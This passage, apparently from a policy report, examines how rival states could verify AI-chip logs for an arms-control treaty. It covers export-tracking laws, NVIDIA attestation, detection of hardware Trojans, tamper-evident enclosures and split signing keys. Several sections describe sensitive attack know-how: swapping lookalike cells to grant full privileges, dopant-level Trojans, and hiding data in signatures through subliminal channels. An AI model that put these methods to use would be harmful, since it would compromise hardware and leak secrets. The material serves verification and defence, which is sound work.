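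NVIDIA denied the allegation. A few days later it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and argued that such features would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025).

Neither side's statements settled whether a signed log from the chips could be trusted. China's argument rested largely on what American politicians wanted future chips to do, which is little evidence about the H20s already in Chinese data centres. NVIDIA denied that its chips had ways for someone to control or enter them remotely. A company could truthfully deny that and still have a copy of every chip's secret from the factory, so China would have to ask about the keys separately.

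### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the tracking bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the bill on 26 March 2026 in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In July, Beijing denounced a move to add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual US defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

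The Chip Security Act had not become law by 8 December 2026. On that day, a senior House Republican released the text of a defence bill that includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, lists the act as one of three export measures in the bill. The House could vote within days.

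*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the act offered in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, so that the department can verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be an inspection, a statement from a reliable company that it still has its chips, or an electronic location check. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and could require anyone involved in designing or selling the chip to supply information for this record.

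The amendment also offers reassurance, since it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area), or hardware changes for location checks. A Chinese lawyer would notice, however, that it does not forbid the department from requiring them, that it leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged, and that its requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States. Unlike an export law, a treaty between rivals would almost certainly have to bind both sides.

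#### How a location check uses the chip's key

In an electronic location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that returns within one millisecond must come from within 100 kilometres of the server. A longer delay proves little, because a slow network can also delay a nearby chip's answer. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

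The check locates whatever computer has the key, which may not be the chip. If a smuggler copied the key before shipping the chip to another country, an ordinary computer at the approved site could respond in the chip's place. Treaty logs use the same method as export enforcement, so they have the same weakness.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement

Without waiting for the law, NVIDIA said in the announcement of 30 November 2026 that it "will require" non-US neoclouds, cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The requirement does not apply to every foreign cloud company, and NVIDIA gave no start date.

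A year earlier the same service was voluntary. NVIDIA first presented it as something customers would install themselves, mainly to find failing parts and wasted power, and repeated that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported an intermediate step, in which cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

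The pressure for the change came from the US government. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and NVIDIA was under heavy scrutiny over smuggling to China. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an executive at one American reseller as saying that if promising to use the software would help to get customers approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". The government controls the licences and NVIDIA controls the partnerships, so commercial dependence passes down the supply chain to the customer, who installs the software.

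To use the service, customers install an agent on each server, a program that can read the machine's state but not change it. The agent's source code is public. On Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, the agent also obtains an attestation report, which the chip signs with a key certified under NVIDIA's root of trust. According to NVIDIA, its attestation service compares the report with the company's own reference measurements and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on request. On Hopper chips, including the H100 and the H20, the service monitors performance but does not perform attestation.

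### Whether export tools spoil the keys for a treaty

Customers could use Fleet Intelligence for years without harming a treaty. But a treaty log on a Blackwell chip would probably start from the same certificates, and perhaps the same reference measurements, that the US government now relies on to enforce export controls against China. A Chinese official would have to defend the use of those keys at home, after Beijing summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its chips.

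Smuggled chips create a conflict between verifying a treaty and enforcing export controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A treaty would require China to enrol these chips, but investigators could use each chip's certificate and serial number to trace it through NVIDIA's sales records to the company that bought it, and perhaps to the smuggler. China would have to either hand over evidence for hundreds of export prosecutions or leave the chips out and make a false declaration.

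The two governments could agree that nobody may use treaty records to enforce export controls. The June amendment would create a duty to supply information, so the US Congress would then have to exempt those records from it. Inspectors could also enrol each chip under a new key without recording its serial number, and rely on seals to avoid counting a chip twice. This would hide where the chip came from, but the new key would have to be independent of the secret fused into the chip, because NVIDIA may have kept a copy of that secret.

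There is a good case that enforcement tools still help. Nobody has run signed checks between distrustful parties on hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and Fleet Intelligence could provide some of the missing experience. For example, a treaty body would want to know how often chips fail checks because of ordinary faults. If one check in 10,000 failed this way, a fleet of 100,000 chips checked daily would produce ten false alarms a day, and inspectors would need a way to resolve them without an international incident. The June amendment would also have the Commerce Department estimate each year, for three years, the cost of defeating the tracking methods at scale, and that estimate would be just as useful for judging a signed log.

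China would benefit from this only if the United States shared it, and part of the department's report could be classified. The experience would also come from companies that want to keep their access to NVIDIA's chips, so it would provide little evidence of how well the methods work against a state determined to cheat. On balance, the methods are worth borrowing, but a treaty should have its own keys, its own lists of approved firmware, and a checking service that NVIDIA does not run.

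### What the United States would need from Huawei

Huawei's Ascend chips are China's best-known alternative to NVIDIA's. If the United States had to verify training runs on them, it would have to consider the Chinese government's power over Huawei.

| Chips being checked | What the maker could help to forge | Who would be deceived or accused |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA chips in the United States | Logs that hide a violation | China, as Verifier |
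| NVIDIA chips in China | Logs that invent a violation | China, as Prover |
| Huawei chips in China | Logs that hide a violation | The United States, as Verifier |

As long as the United States and China both train on NVIDIA chips, China bears the risk of a dishonest maker, both when it checks American logs and when the United States checks Chinese ones. American officials can accept NVIDIA's keys without thinking hard about that risk. They would have reason to think harder about it if China trained on Huawei chips.

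US officials would start by treating Huawei and the Chinese government as a single actor. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and the United States has restricted exports to Huawei since 2019. Huawei denies that it would put backdoors in its products for the government, but US officials would trust that denial about as much as Chinese officials trust NVIDIA's.

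The first difficulty would be counting the chips. The United States can learn from NVIDIA how many chips it has sold, but it cannot get the same information from Huawei. Even a perfect log from 100,000 chips would reveal little if another 100,000 were undeclared. American observers would need access to the factories, or to production records that they could check against other evidence.

A table of public keys would stop Huawei from claiming chips that do not exist. But if Huawei had given a Chinese data centre copies of the private keys from the first day, neither the table nor daily hashes would reveal it. The United States would want observers from both sides present when each chip generates its signing key, as well as evidence that the silicon has no hidden circuitry.

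The United States would also want to read the firmware. Britain has tried this with Huawei's telephone network equipment. From 2010, a centre in Oxfordshire examined the company's source code under the supervision of British officials. In 2018 and 2019 its oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance, in part because the reviewers could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. British officials blamed poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state. Access to source code alone had not been enough, so for a treaty the United States would have to insist on reproducible builds from the beginning.

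China could make every one of these demands of NVIDIA. The United States might find it easier to write reasonable demands if it expected China to make the same ones in return.

### China's own root of trust

China has refused a foreign root of trust before. In the 2000s, while an industry group led mainly by American companies promoted the Trusted Platform Module, China restricted foreign encryption products. Its cryptography authority published a specification for a domestic counterpart, the Trusted Cryptography Module. This module has much the same functions but uses Chinese algorithms, including SM2 for signatures and SM3 for hashes.

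It is hard to establish whether Chinese officials feared a particular backdoor or mainly wanted to support their own industry, and either motive would lead to the same policy. They objected to a security chip whose algorithms and makers they did not control, not to the idea of a chip that measures software and signs the result.

The two designs later moved closer together. Version 2.0 of the Trusted Platform Module lets makers choose among algorithms, including the Chinese ones. A treaty log could similarly use one agreed format, with each entry signed under both an American and a Chinese standard. China may well want two signatures in the post-quantum case too, since it opened its own call for new algorithms in February 2025 instead of adopting NIST's. But on an NVIDIA or Huawei chip, a single company would still have built the circuit that held both keys.

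## Checking that a foreign-made chip matches its design

A state that distrusts a chip's maker can take some of the chips apart and compare their circuits with the published design. It might find a hidden circuit that reads the signing key, or a random number generator whose output the maker can predict. Engineers call such a malicious change a hardware Trojan, and no update can remove one from a finished chip.

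A chip that matches its design perfectly will still contain any backdoor the maker put into the design. The Verifier therefore has to check both that the chip matches the design and that the design has no backdoors. Microscopes can help with the first check, but people have to study the design for the second. Research on Trojans often assumes an honest designer and a dishonest factory, but Baker and colleagues also allow for a dishonest designer, as a rival state must.

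### How inspectors recover a circuit

Chip designers describe a circuit in code. Software converts the code into a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and the connections between them, and then into a layout, a drawing that fixes the position and shape of every part. The factory builds the chip from the layout. Someone could slip in a change at any stage, so inspectors have to work backwards from the silicon:

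1. They pick finished chips at random.
2. They remove the packaging and strip the chip one layer at a time, which engineers call delayering.
3. They photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope.
4. They compare the photographs with the published layout.
5. They recover the netlist from the photographs and compare it with the published design.

Recovering a chip's circuit can go wrong at each step. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on recovering and analysing circuits. Technicians often cut one chip in half first to learn how thick its layers are and what they are made of. They then strip the layers from other chips by etching, polishing or ion bombardment, and have to stop before they damage the next layer. A mistake here is permanent, so a perfect result requires several chips of the same type. The microscope captures only a small area at a time,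 so software has to join the pictures before it identifies the wires and gates. People still have to correct the software's output by hand.

Comparing a scanned layout with the designers' original code is harder still, and Baker and colleagues call it an open research problem. An inspector could instead rerun the design software and check that it produces the same layout, much as reviewers rebuild firmware from source. But the software may give a different result each time, and running it for one modern design can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

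Electrical tests are much cheaper than microscopy, but they can miss a Trojan that, like dormant firmware, stays inactive until triggered. If the trigger is a single 64-bit number, a machine that tries a billion numbers a second could take 585 years to find it. A microscope can reveal the extra circuitry whether or not it is active.

### Inspecting only the security block

Photographing a whole AI chip with one microscope would take years. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) needed about 36 hours to photograph the lowest layer of just under one square millimetre of circuitry. At that rate, a single layer would take about three and a half years for an H100, which measures 814 square millimetres, and 37 hours for a security block of one square millimetre.

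Baker and colleagues therefore suggest scanning only certain components, such as a known security module. The maker would also have to disclose less of its design. It could publish the part that creates keys and signs logs while keeping the arithmetic circuits secret.

A dishonest maker could put a flawless copy of the published block on the chip as a decoy and leave it idle, while another circuit stored the keys and signed the log. Inspectors who looked only at the block would find nothing wrong. They also need to trace the block's wires to confirm that the fused secret leads only to this block, that the block produces the chip's signatures, and that the other processors cannot start without its approval. Those wires run through the upper layers, so a photograph of the lowest layer is not enough.

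A properly connected block can still sign false data if the circuits that read the chip's memory contain a Trojan. Inspectors would have to examine those circuits too, or the Verifier would need independent evidence of what the chip was doing.

### How many chips to sample

Delayering destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose they pick each chip with probability p, and n of the chips have a Trojan. The chance that they pick at least one altered chip is

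1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000, and perhaps using the most expensive imaging on only some of those. At that rate, inspectors choosing at random have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip if there are 1,000, and a 95 per cent chance if there are 3,000.

They also have to recognise the Trojan when they see it. If they recognise an altered chip with probability d, independently each time, the chance of catching the maker falls to

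1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

| Altered chips (n) | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 63% |

Sampling protects the Verifier much better than it protects the Prover. A Prover that wants to hide a large training run needs thousands of altered chips, so sampling is a serious obstacle if d is high. But a maker that wants to frame a foreign customer may need only one chip that signs a false entry, and inspectors would almost certainly miss it.

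If every chip has the same flaw, for example because someone altered the layout before production began, the first chip inspected will have it, and p hardly matters. The chance of detection then depends on why an inspection might miss the flaw. If a speck of dust hides the altered part on one chip, the dust on the next chip will probably be somewhere else. If such failures are independent and d = 0.5, inspecting ten chips gives a 99.9 per cent chance of detection. But if the altered part looks exactly like the original under the microscope, d is zero for every chip, and inspecting more chips will not help.

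d also depends on how inspectors save time. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, and Baker and colleagues propose stripping many copies at once, each to a different layer. This works well when all the copies have the same flaw. If only a few chips are altered, inspectors see just one of the 100 layers on each sampled chip, so d is at most 0.01 for a change confined to one layer. The chance of catching 3,000 altered chips would then fall from 95 per cent to 3 per cent.

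### What experiments show about detection

Puschner and colleagues tested Trojan detection on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations. Each generation is named after a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means smaller parts. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the team could not add Trojans to finished chips, so the chips' designer secretly altered the design files instead. The inspectors had to find the differences between the chips and the altered files without knowing where they were.

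The changes involved standard cells, which are ready-made circuits for simple logical operations. Each chip had four cells that were missing from the altered files and six that differed from them. The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all cells on the 28 nm chip that differed from the files.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) later reanalysed the same photographs by comparing the positions of the vias in pairs of cells. Vias are small metal plugs that connect a cell to the wiring above, and they appear as bright dots. If 12 of the 16 dots in a pair match, the pair scores 0.75. A score of 1 means that the two cells cannot be told apart by their dots.

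| Process | Cells on the chip | Replacements found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Replacements found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 | Different cells that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 1 pair |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 | none |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 1 pair |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 | 5 pairs |

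The new method found every replacement, though on the 65 nm chip it often misclassified bright spots in the photographs as vias. False alarms are manageable because a person can recheck a few hundred suspicious cells.

These results are weaker evidence about d than they seem. Even 18 successes out of 18 on the three older chips are compatible with a true miss rate of about 15 per cent. More importantly, the designer placed the changes at random, whereas an attacker would choose cells that are hard to tell apart.

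The two cells in most lookalike pairs perform opposite operations. For example, an inverter turns a 0 into a 1, while a buffer passes the 0 on unchanged. To show what an attacker could do, Dorschel and colleagues swapped two such cells in a 28 nm layout of Ibex, an open-source processor. The swap made the processor treat every program as having the highest privileges, so any program could read secrets in protected memory. They confirmed the effect in simulation and did not manufacture the chip. The inspection method has a d close to zero against this Trojan, and the team expects sharper photographs to help little.

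The Ibex Trojan is always active, so anyone who runs a program that tries to read protected memory will notice it. Adding a secret trigger would hide it from such tests, but would require changing many more cells, leaving more changes to find under a microscope.

Designers can prevent these swaps by avoiding the nine types of cell in the lookalike pairs. When Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28 nm processor without them, its area grew by only 0.013 per cent. A factory could still insert one of these cells, but it would no longer look like the cell that belongs there. A Verifier can search the published netlist for these cells, so it does not have to trust the designer to leave them out.

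Other precautions at the design stage help, but do not remove the need for inspection. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams with 23 designers tried to protect layouts for a 7 nm process, and three attackers tried to insert Trojans. Even the best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

### Trojans that leave the layout unchanged

An attacker can also change a transistor's composition without changing its shape. Factories add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) altered the type of dopant in selected transistors but left all the wiring the same. Such a change can fix a gate's output permanently at 0 or 1. One target was a circuit derived from the random number generator in an Intel processor.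 A similar change on a logging chip could let the maker predict its signing key.

Becker and colleagues expected their Trojans to escape detailed optical inspection. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues then found a way to see such changes, described in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014). They polished a chip down to the layer where the metal contacts touch the silicon and scanned it with an electron microscope. The beam charges the surface, and the dopants affect how quickly the charge drains away, so different combinations of dopants appear brighter or darker.

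The method needs up to four times the magnification in each direction, so it can take up to 16 times as many pictures. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that an ordinary scan of one encryption circuit takes 77 pictures, which means this method could need about 1,200. This is feasible for a small security block, but very expensive for a whole AI chip. The demonstration used a 180 nm test chip whose designers had added dopant patterns to hinder copying. It showed that dopant changes are visible in principle, but it did not measure how often inspectors would find a few altered transistors among millions of normal ones.

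### The gap to current chips

Most published research concerns chips much older than the H100. In their review, Karadağ and colleagues found that it concentrates on processes from 180 to 28 nm, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers covered FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that the H100 uses, and none covered the newer gate-all-around transistors. They conclude that nobody can properly verify chips from current processes.

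Governments and specialist companies may be able to do more than the public literature shows, since the equipment costs millions of dollars and much of the practical work serves national security. But a state cannot settle a dispute with another state using a finding it cannot explain. Even published results are hard to confirm. Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce key results from all 30 papers that had released tools or data, and succeeded for seven.

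X-rays can resolve much smaller details. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports that researchers mapped part of a modern commercial chip in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nm. They had to cut out a sample less than five thousandths of a millimetre wide and use a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Collecting the data took 40 hours, though Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that this could in theory fall to one hour. Covering one square millimetre would take at least 50,000 such samples, or nearly six years at an hour each, so for now the technique suits spot checks of a few critical places.

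The component that signs the log can use an older manufacturing process. Petrie and Aarne discuss putting a separate processor next to the AI chip or in a plug-in device. If a factory made this processor on a 90 nm or 65 nm process, without lookalike cells, inspectors could check it with methods that researchers have already tried on real chips. The processor would be slower, but hashing samples of memory and signing a log require far less computing power than training a model.

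Another option is a reconfigurable chip, or FPGA. Petrie and Aarne note that an FPGA has a more uniform structure, which may make irregularities easier to spot. Its owner can also load one of many equivalent versions of the logging circuit, so a factory would not know in advance which part of the chip would hold the key.

Either kind of processor would still depend on the AI chip for accurate data.

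### What an open design adds

Reviewers can look for backdoors only if the maker shows them the design. Anyone can study the designs of OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are open-source roots of trust. OpenTitan is a complete security chip design that uses the Ibex processor. Caliptra, which NVIDIA, AMD and other companies started, is a block for manufacturers to build into larger chips.

Aarne and Petrie consider open projects more promising than adapting a commercial security chip. Companies are usually in a hurry to release their products, plan for less capable attackers, and often tie the security functions closely to the rest of a proprietary design. Open projects have few resources, but governments could pay for more reviewers. Reviewers could also try to prove mathematically that a small block of the design is correct, as they could with a small program. Baker and colleagues call such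 proofs laborious but expect AI to reduce the work.

Chip makers may object that publishing a design gives away trade secrets. Baker and colleagues answer that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips, so makers may lose less by publishing than it appears.

An open design still leaves a state attacker several options:

- It could contribute a subtle flaw that the reviewers do not notice.
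- It could leave the published code untouched and alter the layout, as in the Ibex experiment.
- It could install the open block as a decoy.

To compare the silicon with the design, inspectors need the layout and pictures of the standard cells as well as the published code. Factories normally keep the layout and pictures confidential, so a treaty would have to require access to both, at least for the security block.

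### What overseen production adds

Observers in the factory can make it harder to alter a few chips secretly. For the processors that check compliance, Aarne and Petrie propose that each major bloc have someone on site at all times. The manufacturing equipment would make only the approved design unless an international representative authorised a change. An independent body would assign finished chips to testing centres at random, so a dishonest factory could not send its altered chips to a friendly centre. It would also distribute the approved chips to customers at random, so an attacker could not collect an altered batch. The observers could also record the chips' public keys.

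To get a batch of altered chips past these checks, an attacker would have to compromise the equipment without the observers noticing, corrupt the random assignment, and hope that the final sample included no altered chips. Aarne and Petrie judge this extremely difficult even for a small number of chips.

The measures are much weaker against an attacker who alters the layout before it reaches the factory. Dorschel and colleagues point out that one person with access to the files could swap a few cells, and the factory would unknowingly reproduce the change in every chip. Random assignment does not help, because all the chips have the same change. The states could compare a hash of the file that the factory receives with a hash of the layout they approved, which would catch a change made in transit. Only the observers or a microscope could reveal a change made later, inside the factory.

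Both sides would also need to be able to repeat an inspection. If one state destroyed a chip while inspecting it and then claimed to have found a Trojan, its rival could say the finding was mistaken or invented. Inspectors could draw extra chips from the same batch and keep them under joint seal. Inspecting those chips would settle a dispute about a flaw present in every chip, but not one found only in the destroyed chip.

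### What an enclosure adds

After a chip passes every check in the factory, it spends years in the Prover's data centre, where an enclosure can make it harder for the Prover to change the chip or extract its key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting the AI chip and an open-source checking processor in the same enclosure, to make it hard to interfere with either of them or the connection between them.

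A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it. It can be as simple as a seal with a pattern that is hard to copy, and it works only if inspectors return to check it. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an attempt to open it and acts immediately, for example by erasing the signing key or disabling the chip.

| Enclosure | What it adds | What a state attacker could still try |
|---|---|---|
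| Tamper-evident | Evidence of an intrusion at the next inspection | Copying the seal, or using the key before the inspectors return |
| Tamper-responsive | Loss of the key before the attacker can read it | Practising on spare units until it can disable the sensors |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible and estimates that they would take one to five years. It counts tamper-proof enclosures among the main difficulties of more ambitious designs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) explains that these enclosures are difficult partly because AI chips need powerful cooling and very fast connections to other chips. Coolant and cables have to pass through the enclosure wall, and a probe could enter through any opening. The 2024 paper also notes that there is little evidence of how well tamper-proofing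 works in practice.

States could put the wall around a single chip, a server tray or a whole rack. A larger enclosure needs fewer wall openings per chip, but technicians would have to open it more often for repairs. Each repair would give the Prover an excuse to expose the chips, so inspectors would have to be present or replace the seals afterwards.

Aarne and Petrie do not expect early enclosures to withstand a state that has unlimited time alone with them. They would add random inspections, cameras that monitor the hardware without revealing what it computes, and a record of every period when a device had no power. The Prover would have to explain each of these periods. It would also have to send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so that it could not practice breaking into them.

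A Prover that makes its own enclosures has an obvious reason to make them weak. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design and make the enclosures for the other bloc's chips. American engineers would try to build enclosures that China could not open undetected, and Chinese engineers would do the same for American chips. Each side would have to check the other's enclosures for hidden transmitters before putting its most valuable chips inside.

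## Sharing control of keys and log hardware between rival states

Two rival states can each supply part of the system that signs a log, so that neither has to trust the other's part. The closest precedent comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, where Gustavus Simmons and others spent nearly two decades working out how to get trustworthy data from a sensor on a rival's territory.

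### Simmons's sealed seismic sensors

Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) describes a design for seismometers that monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Engineers fit the sensors into a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. Digging the sensors out would shake them, so they would probably record the attempt. Inspectors would also make random visits.

The data was harder to protect. The Prover was the state with the sensor on its soil, and the Verifier was the rival that wanted the readings. Encrypting the seismic readings would have protected them from outsiders but also hidden them from the Prover, which then could not have checked whether the sensor was also sending intelligence about the test site.

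*Remote Monitoring Architectures* (Campbell, Craft and Snyder, 1997) describes a compromise from the early 1970s. A seismic sensor sent its readings unencrypted, so the Prover could read them, and attached a short code computed from the readings and a secret key that the Verifier also had. The Prover could not check the code, so it could not rule out a hidden message in it. With the key, the Prover could have checked the code, but it could also have altered the readings and computed a new code to match.

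The Verifier could hand over each key after the message had been sent. Simmons (1985) points out in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that the Prover would then have to trust the Verifier until the key arrived, and by then any hidden message would have left the country. The shared secret also let the Verifier forge readings, so if it accused the Prover of conducting a test, other states could not tell a genuine record from a forged one.

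Public-key signatures removed most of these difficulties. The Prover gets the public key in advance, so it can check every message before forwarding it but cannot forge one. Other states can also check the signatures. Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (1990) describes a version in which a tamper-proof module signs each block of data and sends it to both superpowers, and perhaps to the United Nations.

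A state could still disown a signed message by claiming that the official who generated the key had defected. The designers therefore wanted the sensor to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it. One side would build several sensors, and the other would take some apart to check for hidden functions. An H100 lacks the first protection because it gets its permanent secret in the factory with no rival state present.

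### Messages hidden in signatures

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a 1978 plan to let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. The United States would move 100 missiles around a field of 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report whether it held a missile, and sign that single bit. The plan led Simmons to discover that the signatures could carry hidden messages, which he called a subliminal channel. Ten extra bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, so if the sensors could hide them in the signatures, the Soviet Union would learn which silos held missiles.

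Simmons showed how to hide a much longer message in the ElGamal signature scheme. The public values are a prime p, a number w and the public key wᵘ mod p, where u is the private key. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, calculates x = wʳ mod p, and finds the y that satisfies

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

The signature is the pair (x, y). A dishonest signer can use a secret message in place of the random r. Anyone who knows u can then recover it from

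r = (m − ux) / y (mod p − 1)

as long as y shares no factor with p − 1. To everyone else, the signature looks perfectly ordinary.

For a related scheme, Anderson gives a simpler method that works even if the recipient does not know the private key. The signer tries random numbers until ten chosen bits of the signature match the hidden message. This takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which is very little work for a computer.

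An AI chip holds more valuable secrets than a missile silo. Suppose the Verifier's side built a chip's logging processor, and the processor can read a 256-bit key that encrypts the Prover's model weights. By leaking ten bits in each hourly log entry, the processor could reveal the whole key in 26 hours. If the Verifier also had a copy of the processor's signing key, the processor could leak all 256 bits in a single P-384 signature.

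Anderson's remedy is a deterministic signature scheme such as RSA. With a fixed message format, each message has only one valid signature, so the signer has no choices in which to hide anything. The Prover must be able to confirm this from outside the processor. Some versions of elliptic-curve signatures calculate the "random" number from the message and the private key, but nobody without that key can check that the processor did so. ML-DSA has the same problem, so moving to it would protect the log from quantum computers but reopen the subliminal channel.

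The United States never carried out the missile plan. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that Simmons attributed this to the plan's cost, not to the flaw he had found.

Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) describes a scheme for the test ban that combines two or more authentication channels, so that each state has to trust only the part it contributed. Every participant can read all the data at any time. An undetectable forgery would require all the participants to act together, and outside arbiters can be convinced that the data is genuine. Simmons called the scheme a complete technical solution.

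That solution assumes that a working sensor system exists and that anyone who cheats will do so by manipulating its data. This assumption is reasonable for a seismometer in concrete, but much less safe for a processor whose only information about an AI chip's activity comes through wires in the Prover's data centre.

### How the test-ban network manages its keys

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which provides for 337 monitoring stations, is not yet in force, but its preparatory commission, the CTBTO, already runs a monitoring system. While states were setting up the network, Sandia researchers recommended public-key signatures for the stations' data and the commands sent to them. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) also warned that the central data centre could be a single point of failure, and advised the states to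 divide trust in key management among several parties. Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* proposed a design for this using technology similar to commercial certificate systems.

Keys could be replaced remotely as early as 1999. The Sandia paper *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*, published that year, demonstrates a command that makes a station change its key pair and then retrieves the new public key.

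The network now has a conventional certificate system. At an April 2026 training course, CTBTO (2026) taught operators to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them at stations. Under the treaty, host states own and operate the stations, so a dishonest host might be able to copy a key as its staff generate it, which Simmons's sealed sensor was meant to prevent.

The seismic network can tolerate a false record better than an AI log could. A large explosion shakes seismometers in many countries, so a false record from one station would conflict with records from others. There is no second record of what one chip's memory contained unless the states install a separate device to make one.

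The CTBTO is also replacing the system that certifies the stations' keys. Its tender, *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services* (2026), covers hardware security modules, which are devices that store signing keys, and the transfer of existing certificates to the new system. The goods and services must come from states that have signed the treaty, which include the United States, Russia and China. The CTBTO gives the technical requirements only to bidders who sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public documents do not show whether officials from more than one state must approve a new certificate.

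### Splitting a signing key between states

Mathematics can enforce joint approval. Suppose two states want to certify chips with a private key, sk, that neither of them knows. Each state chooses its own random number, sk_A or sk_B, and keeps it secret. The joint key is

sk = sk_A + sk_B

Nobody ever calculates this sum. Each state multiplies its own number by the fixed point G on an elliptic curve and publishes the result, and the two results add up to the joint public key, Q. In one common type of signature, called a Schnorr signature, the states sign a message m like this:

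1. Each state picks a new random number, k_A or k_B, and calculates k_A·G or k_B·G. The states exchange hashes of these points, then the points themselves, and add them to get R.
2. Both states calculate e = H(R, Q, m).
3. State A sends s_A = k_A + e·sk_A, and state B sends s_B = k_B + e·sk_B.
4. They add these to get s. The signature is the pair (R, s).

Anyone can check it with the equation

sG = R + eQ

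State A's answer does not reveal sk_A, because k_A is random and secret. If either state refuses to answer, there is no signature.

At the start, the states also have to exchange hashes of their public values before revealing the values themselves. Otherwise state B could generate a private key with public key Q′, wait for state A's value, Q_A, and announce Q′ − Q_A as its own. The joint public key would then be Q′, and B could sign alone.

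A split key produces one ordinary signature, so it suits a chip whose boot ROM has room for only one public key. Separate signatures from each state, as in Aarne and Petrie's scheme for firmware updates, require a chip that can check several signatures, but they show who approved what and let each state use its own algorithm. Separate signatures are also simpler with ML-DSA, which is harder to split because the signer often has to discard a candidate signature and start again.

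Splitting a key between rival states works only for a new key. If NVIDIA divided an existing firmware key between Washington and Beijing, any copy of the whole key NVIDIA had already made would still work.

#### Allowing for absences

A state might lose its part of the key in a fire or be unreachable in an emergency. In a k-of-n scheme, any k of n holders can sign. The simplest case is two out of three, which uses a straight line:

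f(x) = sk + cx

where c is a random number. The three holders receive f(1), f(2) and f(3). If sk is 7 and c is 5, they get 12, 17 and 22. Any two of these points fix the line, and its value at x = 0 is the key. For instance, the first two give 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. Real schemes do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that one number on its own reveals nothing about the key.

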